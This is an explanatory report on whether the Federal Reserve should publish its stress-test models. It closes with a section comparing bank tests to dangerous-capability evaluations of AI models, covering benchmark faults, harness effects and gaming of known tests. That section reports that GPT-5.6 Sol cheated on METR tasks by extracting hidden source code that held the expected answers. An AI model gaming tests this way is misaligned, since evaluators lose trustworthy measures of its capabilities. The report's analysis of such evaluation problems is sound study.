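The bank's knowledge of the asset now matters, because a good asset is more likely to pass than a bad one. Suppose an asset worth nothing in a crisis passes 25 percent of the time, one worth $1 passes 75 percent of the time, and the chance rises evenly in between. If failing costs the bank 25 cents, it invests when the asset would be worth at least 50 cents in a crisis, exactly as society would want. If failing costs $1.05, it invests only when the asset would be worth at least 90 cents. At 90 cents, the bank has a 70 percent chance of gaining 45 cents and a 30 percent chance of losing $1.05, so it breaks even on average.

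The table gives society's average gain if all values of ω between zero and $1 are equally likely. In the last row, the regulator has lowered the pass mark so that the worst asset passes 64 percent of the time and the best 96 percent.

| Policy | When the bank invests | Society's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimate | Whenever the estimate passes | 2.1 cents |
| Secret estimate, failing costs 25 cents | ω of 50 cents or more | 4.2 cents |
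| Secret estimate, failing costs $1.05 | ω of 90 cents or more | 1.6 cents |
| Secret estimate, failing costs $1.05, easier test | ω of 51 cents or more | 5.7 cents |

With the original pass mark, secrecy is better than disclosure as long as it does not make the bank too cautious. In this example, the two are equally good when the bank requires investments to be worth at least about 87 cents in a crisis. If the bank requires more than that, society loses more from the sound investments the bank avoids than it gains from the bank avoiding bad ones.

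The last row illustrates Leitner and Williams' main result. If the regulator can choose the pass mark freely, secrecy is always better than full publication, because the regulator can make the test easier until the bank is no longer too cautious. Even with an easier test, the bank's fear of failing discourages much of the risk-taking that the high pass mark prevented before.

This result depends on the regulator setting a pass mark that suits the bank, but a regulator usually has to apply one pass mark to many banks. Suppose half of them do not mind failing and the other half would never risk it. Under secrecy, the first half buy the risky asset whatever it is worth, and the second half never buy it. Society then gets only half of what it would gain from publication with the same pass mark. Leitner and Williams find that publication can be better when banks differ this much.

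A regulator can also disclose part of what it knows, for example by speaking only when its model rates an asset very highly. Banks then buy the approved asset too freely, but they take silence about other assets as a warning. The journal version of the paper, Leitner and Williams (2023), concludes that some disclosure may be best if banks have a large appetite for risk or if capital shortfalls are not very costly. Partial disclosure works only if the regulator keeps to its announced policy, since it would be tempted to stay silent about good assets too.

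The theory assumes that the bank knows more than the regulator about the asset. Where both are ignorant, as they may have been about house prices in 2006, the bank has less private knowledge for a secret test to draw out. The theory also treats the quality of the regulator's model as fixed, so it omits one of the main arguments for publication, that outsiders can improve the model. Even within the theory, a better model does not clearly favour secrecy or publication, because it makes a secret test a better incentive but also reduces the regulator's need to rely on what the bank knows.

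### Shared holdings and weaker internal models

A published model can make banks' holdings more alike, just as a common formula can, because every bank has a reason to buy the assets whose risk the model underestimates. Leitner and Williams expect that partial disclosure could too. If a regulator publishes its model's results for a few sample portfolios, banks can be sure of the result only for those portfolios, so too many of them may copy the samples. This prediction comes from an extension of their theory, and they do not test it with data on banks' holdings.

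Banks may also put less effort into measuring risk themselves. In the theory, a bank that has to pay to find out what an asset is worth will do so only if the regulator's model is secret, because otherwise it can follow the model. Frame and colleagues suspect that something like this happened at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, although they think investors' belief that the government would rescue the firms also reduced the incentive to manage risk well. But Leitner and Williams note that when the model is secret, a bank may spend money on predicting the regulator's result if that is cheaper than measuring the actual risk. Publishing the model would at least save that expense.

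### What outsiders can do with a published model

People affected by a secret model have no good way to check it. The economist Paul Kupiec, in *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, argues that confidentiality prevents independent checks of the accuracy of supervisors' models, and uses data from the 2008 crisis to show how inaccurate models could lead banks to put resources in the wrong places. Because OFHEO had published every equation in its model, Frame and colleagues could identify the old parameters as a major cause of failure. But they did this only after the rescue, so publication did not lead to a correction in time.

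Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did not release data on individual loans during those years, so the researchers had to use a commercial dataset that covered many of the same mortgages. Outsiders can check the arithmetic of a published formula, but they also need data on how the loans performed to find out whether its predictions are right. A regulator that publishes only the formula gives the firms, which have that data, a considerable advantage over everyone else who might comment on it.

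Publishing the test also helps firms plan. Banks complained that they could do their best to prepare for a secret test and still fail it, at considerable cost. Leitner and Williams cite evidence that banks reduced mortgage lending when they were unsure how regulators would treat certain mortgages. The evidence concerns a different rule, but a secret stress test could plausibly have a similar effect. Banks that can't predict their result may also hold more capital than they need to pass. The extra capital is expensive for shareholders but makes the banks safer, and Barr expects banks to hold less of it once they can predict the result.

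A firm that knows how the regulator reached its figure can also dispute it. This matters for fairness because a capital requirement can cost a bank a lot of money. A correct complaint can also improve the regulator's model. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that the Federal Reserve has delayed its new capital buffers to take account of public comments on its models.

The comments may be one-sided, though. Barr warns that banks will object to parts of a model that raise their capital requirements and keep quiet about parts that underestimate risk. Suppose a model has ten errors that each change required capital by $1 billion. Five raise it and five lower it, so the total is right. If the regulator corrects only the first five, because those are the ones banks point out, the model has half as many errors but the requirement is $5 billion too low. To prevent this, the regulator would have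 to look for the other five errors itself, or give people who do not own bank shares the data and a reason to find them.

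## Why did the Federal Reserve withhold parts of its stress-test models, and why did it stop?

The Federal Reserve has published stress-test results since 2009, but until October 2025 it withheld the details a bank would need to calculate its own result. It feared that banks would game the models and copy them. It gave up this policy mainly because in 2020 it had made the test result part of each large bank's capital requirement. Banks could then argue that the models worked like a regulation, and that they had a right to see and comment on them.

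### What banks could see from 2009 to 2024

The first stress test was an emergency measure. By the autumn of 2008, large banks could not give investors a credible account of their mortgage losses, so investors assumed the worst. In 2009, the Treasury and the bank regulators tested 19 of the most important institutions against a recession deeper than forecasters expected. They published the scenario, the basic method and a result for each institution. Barr, who worked at the Treasury at the time, recalls that ten of the 19 had to raise a total of $75 billion, and that nine of them found private investors within six months. Investors believed the figures partly because the government would support any bank that could not raise the money.

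In the annual tests that followed, the Fed could block a bank's payments to shareholders if the bank's projected capital was too low or if supervisors thought it planned its capital badly. Supervisors also examined the projections each bank made with its own models, so banks had a reason to take those models seriously.

Each year the Fed also described its models in general terms. In February 2019, it promised significantly more information, starting with that year's test (Federal Reserve, 2019). *Enhanced Disclosure of the Models* (Federal Reserve, 2019) provided for fuller descriptions of the models, projected loss rates for groups of similar loans, and loss rates for hypothetical portfolios. A bank could use these to judge roughly how the Fed would treat a typical credit card loan, but it could not run its own loans through the model because the Fed did not release the complete equations.

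### Why the Fed kept the rest secret

Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, replied to complaints that the models were a "black box" in a 2013 speech, *Stress Testing Banks: What Have We Learned?* He agreed that banks should understand in general terms how the models worked. But he thought that if the Fed disclosed everything, banks might adopt its models instead of developing their own, which would create a "model monoculture".

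The 2019 notice also used the phrase "model monoculture" and added two other reasons. Banks that knew the models fully could game them, and if many did so, they might end up with similar assets. The Fed was also concerned that copied models would miss risks peculiar to one bank. Suppose a bank specialises in loans to shipping companies. If the Fed fits a model to the corporate loans of all large banks, few of those loans will be to shipping companies, and a bank that adopts the model may stop studying the risk it most needs to understand.

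The Fed issued a policy statement on stress testing at the same time. Reg Report's *Fed publishes final stress test policy statement* (2019) lists independence, robustness and stability, and conservatism among the statement's principles. Independence meant that the Fed would make its own estimates instead of relying on the banks'. If banks copied the Fed's models, the two sets of estimates would no longer be independent, even though the Fed still made its own.

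Secrecy did more to stop banks from gaming the stress tests than to stop them from copying the Fed's models. A bank can't easily tailor its assets to an equation it has never seen. But the Fed's projection limited what a bank could pay its shareholders even if the bank's own model gave a different result, so every bank had a reason to find out how the Fed made its projections.

### Did secrecy keep banks' models different?

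Banks could learn much about the models from published results. Suppose the projected loss on credit cards depends only on the share of borrowers with low credit scores. If the projected loss is 14 percent at a bank where 20 percent of borrowers have low scores, and 20 percent at a bank where 40 percent do, a third bank where 30 percent do can expect a loss of about 17 percent. The actual models have many more variables, but banks could draw on the Fed's published results for many banks over many years. This method works poorly for a bank whose assets are unlike those of the others.

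*Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala, 2015) found that projected losses in the 2013 and 2014 tests were almost perfectly correlated across the banks that took both. A bank could therefore use one year's result to predict how it would compare with other banks the next year, but not necessarily to predict its own loss. For example, if three banks have projected losses of 3, 5 and 7 percent one year and 4, 6 and 8 percent the next, the correlation is perfect even though each bank's loss rises by one percentage point. The finding is thus compatible with the banks' complaint that their results were too volatile.

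If banks had been copying the Fed's models, their projections should have moved closer to the Fed's. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York looked for this convergence and reported their findings on its blog, *Liberty Street Economics*, in 2014 and 2015. The combined figures for all banks gave mixed results. Even clear convergence would have been hard to interpret, because two forecasters who work separately also converge if both improve. Nobody could check which projections were better, since the hypothetical recession never happened.

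The evidence that banks' assets became more alike is clearer. In *Stress Testing Effects on Portfolio Similarities Among Large US Banks*, Falk Bräuning and José Fillat (2019) used supervisory data on individual loans and found that the tested banks' portfolios had grown more similar since the annual tests began. Banks with poor results tended to make their portfolios more like those of banks that had done well.

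A bank did not need the Fed's equations to do this, because the published results showed which banks had done well. The tests may also have moved banks out of assets that really were dangerous, making each bank safer but the system more uniform. Other new rules and low interest rates affected all large banks in the same years and may explain some of the change. The evidence is still enough to reject the idea that withholding the equations kept banks diverse, but it cannot show whether publishing the equations would have made banks even more alike.

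### How the UK and the EU divide the work

The Bank of England collects projections that banks make with their own models and compares them with estimates from its own models before deciding on the results. Benjamin's *The future of stress testing* describes an approach that recently replaced the Bank's 2015 framework. Banks now submit projections only every second year, according to LexisNexis' *BoE delivers speech on new stress test approach for banks*. In the years between, the Bank runs a simpler test in-house. It also runs exploratory exercises on new or structural risks.

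When the Bank of England's estimate differs from a bank's, both have a reason to look for a mistake. The bank may have been too optimistic, or the Bank of England's model may have missed something about the bank's business. This method costs more, and it requires supervisors who can tell these two causes apart. As the studies of internal models showed, a bank short of capital has a reason to submit a favourable estimate.

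In the EU-wide test, which the European Banking Authority co-ordinates, banks also project many of their losses themselves, using a common method that the Authority publishes in advance. The method fixes many assumptions, including that each bank's balance sheet keeps the same size and composition during the crisis. Supervisors then challenge the banks' results.

In the United States, the Fed calculates the losses, so a bank can reproduce most of the calculation once the Fed has published its equations and parameters. A European bank can improve its result by submitting an optimistic estimate, if its supervisor accepts it. An American bank can't do that where the Fed uses its own estimate, but it can buy assets whose losses the Fed's model underestimates. Publishing the model makes it easier for all banks to exploit the same error.

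### How the test became part of a capital requirement

Before 2020, the stress test was separate from banks' ordinary capital requirements. Banks complained about this and about how hard the results were to predict. The Fed responded by creating the stress capital buffer. It also stopped blocking shareholder payments by banks with poor planning, and left the assessment of planning to ordinary supervision.

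Under the new buffer, a larger projected loss usually meant a higher capital requirement, so the models became much more important in law. Barr now thinks this moved stress testing towards regulation and away from supervision, where officials can consider a bank's circumstances.

American law generally requires a government agency to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before the rule can bind anyone. In December 2024, bank trade associations sued the Fed, arguing that it should have done this for its models and scenarios. Earlier that month, expecting the lawsuit, the Fed had announced that it would publish all the models that determine banks' hypothetical losses and revenue, along with each year's scenarios, and invite comments on them. It cited changes in administrative law as a reason.

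Michelle Bowman, who later became the Fed's Vice Chair for Supervision, supported the change but criticised its timing. FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* quotes her as disappointed that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable". Barr, who had held the same post from 2022, agreed that the lawsuit had prompted the change but thought the Fed had responded in the wrong way. He argued that if the Fed stopped using the results to set capital requirements, it would no longer have a legal reason to publish the models.

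### From the proposal to the final rules

GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models* reports that the Fed's board voted 6 to 1 on 24 October 2025 to propose the change. The proposal appeared in the Federal Register the following month. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) describes two parts. The first covered the models, the design of scenarios, and a permanent process for inviting comments on scenarios and on material changes to the models. The second contained the 2026 scenarios and the models the Fed had used to generate them. In the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (2025), staff asked the board to approve both.

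Barr objected in particular to the Fed publishing the model documents before it had decided whether doing so was a good idea. If the comments had persuaded the board that disclosure did more harm than good, it could not have made the documents secret again. It could only have changed the models until the published versions were out of date.

The Fed extended the comment deadline to 21 February 2026 to give people more time. It did not want to use the new models until it had considered the comments. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026), the 2026 test would instead largely follow the method published in June 2025. In the Fed's scenario, unemployment rose to 10 percent, house prices fell by about 30 percent and commercial property prices fell by 39 percent.

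On 4 February, the board also froze capital buffers until 2027 to give the Fed time to correct any deficiencies that comments revealed in its models, according to Bloomberg's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026). Barr dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026). He had predicted that requiring the Fed to invite comments would make the tests stagnate, and he saw the freeze at "outdated levels" as an example.

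It is a weak example because the board chose to wait during a single year of transition, and publishing a model does not require a regulator to stop using the old one. The freeze may not have reduced capital requirements, either. In June, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the banks' combined capital ratio had fallen by less than in any test since the 2020 reform. New buffers based on that result would probably have been lower at some banks. But Barr had described the proposed scenario as one of the milder ones the Fed had used, so the good result does not necessarily mean the banks were safer.

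The board adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026, again by 6 votes to 1 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Federal Reserve (2026) said the rules would increase public accountability and make capital requirements less volatile. On 3 December, the trade groups told a federal court in Ohio that they were dropping their lawsuit (Hill, 2026). The case therefore changed the Fed's policy without settling whether the law had required the change.

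| | Before the reform | Under the final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Models | General descriptions and sample results | Full documentation, with public comment on material changes |
| Scenarios | The Fed published them without inviting comments | The Fed invites comments every year |
| Market shocks for banks with large trading books | One | Two, with the larger loss counting for each bank |
| Basis of the capital buffer | The latest test | The average of the latest two tests, from 2028 |

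### Two shocks and a two-year average

Banks with large trading books face a sudden change in market prices as well as the test's recession. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* reports that the Fed will now apply two such shocks each year and use whichever causes the bank the larger loss.

A second shock makes some kinds of gaming harder. Suppose a bank would lose $6 billion in shock A and $4 billion in shock B, and it can rearrange its trades to shift losses from A to B dollar for dollar. If only A counts, the bank can shift $4 billion and report a loss of $2 billion, although it would now lose $8 billion in B. If the larger loss counts, the best it can do is lose $5 billion in each shock, which lowers its projected loss by $1 billion instead of $4 billion.

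This works only if protection against one shock increases the bank's losses from the other. In earlier tests, some banks bought cheap insurance against the deep recession. A bank that can do the same for both shocks needs only two contracts. Every bank with a large trading book also faces the same two shocks, so all have a reason to buy similar protection and neglect a third kind of shock.

A bank can prepare for a scenario only if it sees the scenario before the date the Fed records its assets. FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests* reports that one member of the board acknowledged that banks might adjust their balance sheets after seeing a proposed scenario. She thought the freeze on buffers reduced the danger in 2026, because the result would not affect a bank's requirement. That protection ends in 2027. The final rules change the test's timetable, but even a well-chosen date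 would only keep banks from preparing for the scenario, and they could still prepare for the models, which they know all year.

The two-year average addresses the banks' complaint about volatility. If X(t) is a bank's result in year t, its averaged result is

B(t) = [X(t) + X(t − 1)] / 2,

and the change from one year to the next is

B(t) − B(t − 1) = [X(t) − X(t − 2)] / 2.

If each year's result varies independently around the same average, results two years apart typically differ as much as results one year apart, so averaging halves the typical annual change. The Fed estimates that its changes together will reduce annual volatility by about 50 percent, close to the reduction in this simple case.

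Averaging results over two years helps less if changes in risk last. Suppose a bank's result moves up or down at random each year and stays at its new level until the next move. Averaging then reduces the typical annual change by only about 29 percent. It also delays the response to real danger. If a bank's loans become riskier and its projected fall in capital rises by two percentage points, its buffer rises by one point in the first year and another in the second. Averaging therefore does more harm when changes in the results reflect what the banks have done than when they are mostly noise.

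### The disputed $115 billion

In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) argued that the proposal would weaken the test even if no bank gamed it, because the Fed was changing the models as well as publishing them. The changes to the models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, equivalent to about $115 billion of capital.

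One change he criticised removed regional differences from the mortgage model. Suppose each of a bank's mortgages is a $65,000 loan on a $100,000 house. If all house prices fall by 30 percent, each house is worth $70,000 and still covers its loan. If prices instead fall by 10 percent in regions with half the houses and by 50 percent elsewhere, the average fall is the same, but half the houses are worth $50,000 and no longer cover their loans. A model that uses only the national average would miss all these losses. With larger loans, ignoring regional differences could instead make the projected losses too high.

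If mortgages in volatile regions earn more interest, a published model of this kind also gives every bank a reason to buy them. Barr expected disclosure to concentrate banks' assets in this way.

The $115 billion is an increase in projected capital, and capital requirements would fall by less. If the new models improve the result of the earlier example bank, which has a buffer of 3.3 percent, by one point, the formula gives 2.3 percent. But the minimum is 2.5 percent, so the bank's requirement falls by only 0.8 points. A bank already at the minimum gets no reduction.

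The Fed also proposed to change how it projects banks' revenue and expenses, and said this would largely offset the effect of the other changes. Barr doubted that the offset would last. The new revenue model would use the banking industry's own estimates of some kinds of income and expense, which banks would have a reason to make more optimistic. The reform would then weaken the independence that the Fed had made a principle of stress testing in 2019.

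The Fed maintains that the final rules will not materially change total capital requirements, but part of the revenue model is still unsettled. According to 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the Fed is inviting more comments on how it projects non-interest income because it wants the model to better reflect differences between banks' businesses. The revenue projections are supposed to keep total requirements from falling, so the Fed's claim depends partly on how this part of the model is settled.

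Barr also opposed less cautious models because the test considers each bank separately and leaves out the losses that banks in trouble would cause one another, for example through forced selling. Cautious assumptions elsewhere in the test help to make up for this omission, but only crudely. A pessimistic assumption about credit cards mainly affects banks that issue them, and those may not be the banks most exposed to other banks' troubles. Still, Barr was right that removing the caution without putting anything in its place leaves a gap.

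### Bowman, the banks and Barr

Bowman saw the secret models as a problem of public accountability as much as accuracy. In *Fed's Bowman says changes to bank stress test coming soon*, Schroeder (2026) quotes her promise to "finally close the book on an opaque and unnecessarily unpredictable framework". Under the old system, a bank could not check the calculation behind its own capital requirement, and it could reasonably object to that even if it trusted the Fed.

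Barr compared full disclosure to giving out the questions before an exam. The comparison fits a test meant to reveal something about a bank that neither the bank nor the supervisor knows. It fits a capital requirement less well, because regulators want banks to know that a riskier asset will require more capital, and the standardised approaches have always been public. Since 2020, the stress test has had to serve as both that kind of test and a capital requirement.

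In a joint statement on the final rules, bank trade groups said that transparency and public participation would make the test more accurate and allow more careful capital planning. More careful planning can let a bank hold less capital. Suppose a bank's requirement averages 10 percent but may rise to 11 percent without much warning, so the bank keeps its ratio at 11.5 percent. If the requirement now rises no higher than 10.5 percent, the bank can keep its ratio at 11 percent and have the same half-point margin. The average requirement hasn't changed, but the bank has less capital to meet a real crisis. The Fed's claim that requirements will stay about the same and Barr's claim that banks will have less capital can therefore both be true.

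The banks were organised enough to produce the one-sided comments that Barr feared. The Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association, SIFMA and other groups sent a joint letter about the proposal on 20 February (SIFMA, 2026). The letter does not prove that the Fed listened only to the banks, and some of their corrections may have been right. Barr's point was that the Fed had made several models less conservative in the proposal itself, before anyone had commented.

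He also expected the models to become rigid, as the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac test had. The Fed has more freedom than the regulator of those firms, because it can change its models every year and the final rules require it to invite comments only on material changes. The work may still slow it down. Its staff must publish the scenarios, read and answer the comments, and run the test within a year, and Barr doubted they had the resources. But the earlier system was not very quick either, since the Fed phased in material changes over two years.

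Barr uses "monoculture" more broadly than the 2019 notice did. In the notice, the main concern was that banks would copy the Fed's models. Barr's concern is that banks will invest less in any models of their own and manage their business to suit the Fed's, which they could do without copying them. Bowman answered that banks already run several internal tests and should discuss the findings with their examiners, and she saw "tremendous value in comparing notes". Comparing findings will be valuable only as long as the tests differ, and the Fed has fewer ways to make a bank keep a serious model of its own now that it can no longer block dividends because of poor planning.

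Barr instead proposed separating the stress test from capital requirements. Most banks would have a fixed buffer of 2.5 percent, and the largest banks with big trading books would have more. The Fed could then keep its models partly secret and run several scenarios without changing any bank's requirement. It had already run such scenarios on a small scale while Barr was in charge of supervision, including one with high inflation and weak growth. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, also wants the Fed to stop setting capital with the test and use it as a flexible supervisory tool.

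Barr's plan would protect the stress test as a source of information, because banks would gain little by gaming it. But the capital requirement would be cruder. Barr admits that the fixed buffer would no longer depend on the risks found in the test. Two banks of the same type would get the same buffer even if one lost twice as much in every scenario. The regulation that replaced the test for trading risk would also be public, so banks would have a new formula to study.

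### What the tests from 2027 could show

The June 2026 results are a poor baseline for judging the reform. The Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Tests 2026* shows that by then banks could read the proposed models and scenarios, but the results did not affect their buffers, so they had little to gain from gaming the test. Earlier years are a better baseline. From 2027, banks will know the models in full and their capital will again depend on the results.

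The 2.5 percent minimum buffer may help researchers detect gaming. A better result lowers the requirement for a bank whose projected losses are well above the level at which the minimum applies, but does nothing for a bank far below that level. If banks are exploiting the published models, those with buffers above the minimum should move further into assets that the Fed's models treat leniently. If both groups buy the same assets, another cause, such as higher returns on those assets, is more likely. The two groups also differ in size and business, so researchers would have to compare each bank with its own past.

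| Claim | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|
| Banks will game the models | Banks with more to gain move into assets for which the Fed projects smaller losses than the banks' own models do |
| Comments will lower capital | New models project smaller losses than old ones for the same loans and the same scenario |
| Banks' models will converge | Banks' own projections move closer to the Fed's and to one another |
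| Banks' assets will converge | Portfolios grow more similar faster than they did before 2025 |
| Buffers will be less volatile | Annual changes from 2028 are about half as large as before |
| Outsiders will improve the models | Comments lead to corrections, including some that raise projected losses |

The Fed could answer the question about comments fairly directly if it kept running its old models alongside the new ones and published both results. Otherwise, the effect of changing the models will be hard to separate from the effects of each year's new scenario and different loans. Even with both results, a lower projection might correct a real error, so it would help to see whether the Fed also makes corrections that raise projected losses, and who asked for them.

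The Fed could test whether banks' models are converging by giving all the banks the same hypothetical portfolio, as European supervisors already do for internal models. Otherwise, two banks' projections may grow more alike simply because the banks now own similar loans. The effect on volatility will take longest to measure, because the first buffer based on an average will come in 2028 and researchers will need several more to distinguish a lasting reduction from a few quiet years.

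None of these measurements would show whether the models predict losses correctly in a crisis. Outsiders can test the models on the 2007–09 recession if the Fed provides enough loan data, but the models' designers already know what happened then. A new recession would be a better test, but it could still mislead if the government supported borrowers on the scale it did in 2020, because banks' losses would then be small whatever flaws the models had.

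## Which of these problems also arise in testing AI models for dangerous capabilities?

Three of the four worries about common risk models also apply to tests of AI models, while the fourth, forced selling, has no direct counterpart. Developers who rely on the same test share its mistakes, they can game a test they know in advance, and they may do less testing of their own once a regulator prescribes a test.

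At least two authors have looked to banking for lessons about AI. Kathryn Judge describes the history and uses of bank stress tests in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a paper for Microsoft. Mehta (2026) translates six parts of the Basel rules into rules for AI developers in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*. Mehta's paper is a proposal with no experiments, so evidence on how well the comparison holds has to come from AI tests.

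### From a threat to a decision

A dangerous-capability assessment starts with a threat, such as a criminal with little training who wants to break into a hospital's computers. The assessors cannot let a model attack a real hospital, so they choose tasks that stand in for the attack. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) gives the example of handing a model code with a security flaw. The assessors then try to bring out the model's best performance through prompts, tools and training, a step called elicitation. They score the results and compare the score with a threshold. A score above the threshold leads to a decision, such as adding safeguards or postponing the release.

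Suppose there are 100 flawed programs and the threshold is 50 flaws found. If the model has a 10 percent chance of finding a given flaw in one attempt, and its attempts are independent, it will find about 10 flaws with one attempt at each program and about 65 with ten attempts. Whether the model falls far below the threshold or well above it therefore depends on one choice about elicitation, the number of attempts allowed. An attacker who loses nothing by failing can also try ten times, so the higher figure is the relevant one for this threat.

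*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that interpreting a test result properly, or comparing it with another, requires knowing what kind of attacker the assessors had in mind. It cites RAND Corporation research which found that small differences in participants' expertise and resources can greatly affect the results of biology tests. Two careful assessors can therefore disagree about a model because one assumed the attacker was a student and the other assumed a trained biologist.

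A stress test calculates what a bank would lose in a hypothetical recession, whereas capability assessors observe what a model does. A genuine success therefore proves that the model can do the task, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because better elicitation might have produced a success. Assessors also have little data on how well their tasks represent real attacks, while bank supervisors can at least look at past recessions.

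The options after a bad result also differ. Judge points out that American regulators could run a rigorous test in 2009 because the Treasury had $700 billion to recapitalise weak banks. Mehta notes that AI has no such backstop. If an assessment finds a danger in a model that anyone can already download, the developer can't take the copies back.

### Why forced selling does not carry over

Forced selling spreads from bank to bank through market prices, but nothing comparable connects one developer's test result to another's. If a developer postpones a release because its model scored above a danger threshold, the scores of all other models do not change. Mehta lists this kind of difference among the limits of the comparison, since no market continuously reprices the risk that a developer poses.

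Developers could still herd. If five of them used the same test and it wrongly classified a harmless skill as dangerous, all five might postpone releases in the same month. The delays could be expensive, but they would not make any developer's next test result worse.

Mehta describes two other ways trouble could spread. If stricter rules apply only above a certain level of capability, developers may race to reach that level first or hide their progress. A jailbreak (a technique for getting around a model's safeguards) found on one developer's system may also work on others. A race involves feedback between firms, but it works through decisions about training and release and does not need a common test. Shared weakness to a jailbreak is closer to several banks owning the same bad asset, and it would exist even if every developer had used a different test.

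This difference affects what regulators can adopt from banking. Mehta proposes safety requirements that tighten when AI capabilities are advancing quickly, modelled on capital requirements that rise in booms. In banking, much of the case for such requirements rests on the cycle of borrowing, losses and forced sales. Mehta defends the AI version mainly by arguing that it would discourage races between developers, so the proposal depends on whether it would.

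### Errors in tests that everyone uses

The best public evidence of faulty AI tests concerns tests of general capabilities such as programming and mathematics. These tests do not assess dangerous capabilities, but developers use some of them in safety decisions. OpenAI, for example, tracks progress in programming under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs.

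SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard test of programming. It contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and a model passes a problem if its repair satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI released this version in 2024 to remove faulty problems from an earlier one, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models could not solve consistently. The audit found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them, even though three experts had approved each one. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark.

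Many of the faulty problems had tests that were too strict. In one case the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", but the description never gave that name, so a model could repair the software correctly and still fail. Faults like this made every developer's models look weaker than they were.

Another fault made the models look stronger. OpenAI found that one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google could each reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions, which they must have seen in training. It concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many of these tests itself, now also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

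OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of these tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. The newer benchmark had many of the same faults as the older one. Both took their tasks from the history of software projects, where programmers write tests to check one particular change and have no reason to allow for other correct solutions.

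Epoch AI had a similar experience with FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. At one point it knew of uncorrected errors in 2 percent of the problems and, to be cautious, assumed an error rate of 10 percent. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the final figure at 42 percent. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12.

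All but twelve of the remaining FrontierMath problems are private, which helps keep them out of training data. But this also means few outsiders can check them for mistakes, which may be why so many mistakes remained. The Federal Reserve faced the same difficulty when it kept its models partly secret. The privacy also doesn't apply equally to all developers, because OpenAI, which paid for FrontierMath's development, has exclusive access to part of it.

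Different tests can also omit the same capabilities. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) sorted the questions in a collection of benchmarks by the capabilities and risks that matter under the EU's AI Act. It found 9,502 questions on handling several kinds of input, such as text and images, but only 17 on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, five on acting autonomously, and none on evading human oversight, self-replication or doing AI research. Adding more public benchmarks therefore does not necessarily cover more dangers. Developers may still test for these capabilities, since they also have specialised tests of their own and the count dates from 2025.

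When testing for dangerous capabilities, overestimating a model is safer than underestimating it. A test that is too strict hides a capability, so the developer may release a dangerous model. A test that checks too little, or whose answers the model has memorised, makes the model look more capable than it is, which can cause an expensive false alarm.

### One model, several scores

Test results also depend on the harness, the software that passes a task to a model, carries out the model's actions and determines what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals a model has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the best scores from September 2026 for OpenAI's newest released model with two different harnesses. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every developer, and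 99.9 percent with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing memory.

The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. When ARC Prize varied the reasoning effort, Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 percent in the standard harness. In the other harness, it scored at least 96.7 percent, even with reasoning effort set to "none".

OpenAI had found the same thing with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the record instead of dropping moves from it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

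METR, an independent tester of AI models, had a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks at which the model has a 50% success rate. In some tasks Sol broke the rules, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's (2026) estimate of Sol's time horizon depended on how it treated these cases.

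| Model and test | Choice made by the tester | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| | Harness with OpenAI's memory features | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public ARC-AGI-3 games | Official harness | 13.3% |
| | Reasoning kept, long records summarised | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's time horizon | Cheating counts as failure | 11.3 hours |
| | Tasks with cheating left out | 71 hours |
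| | Cheating counts as success | More than 270 hours |

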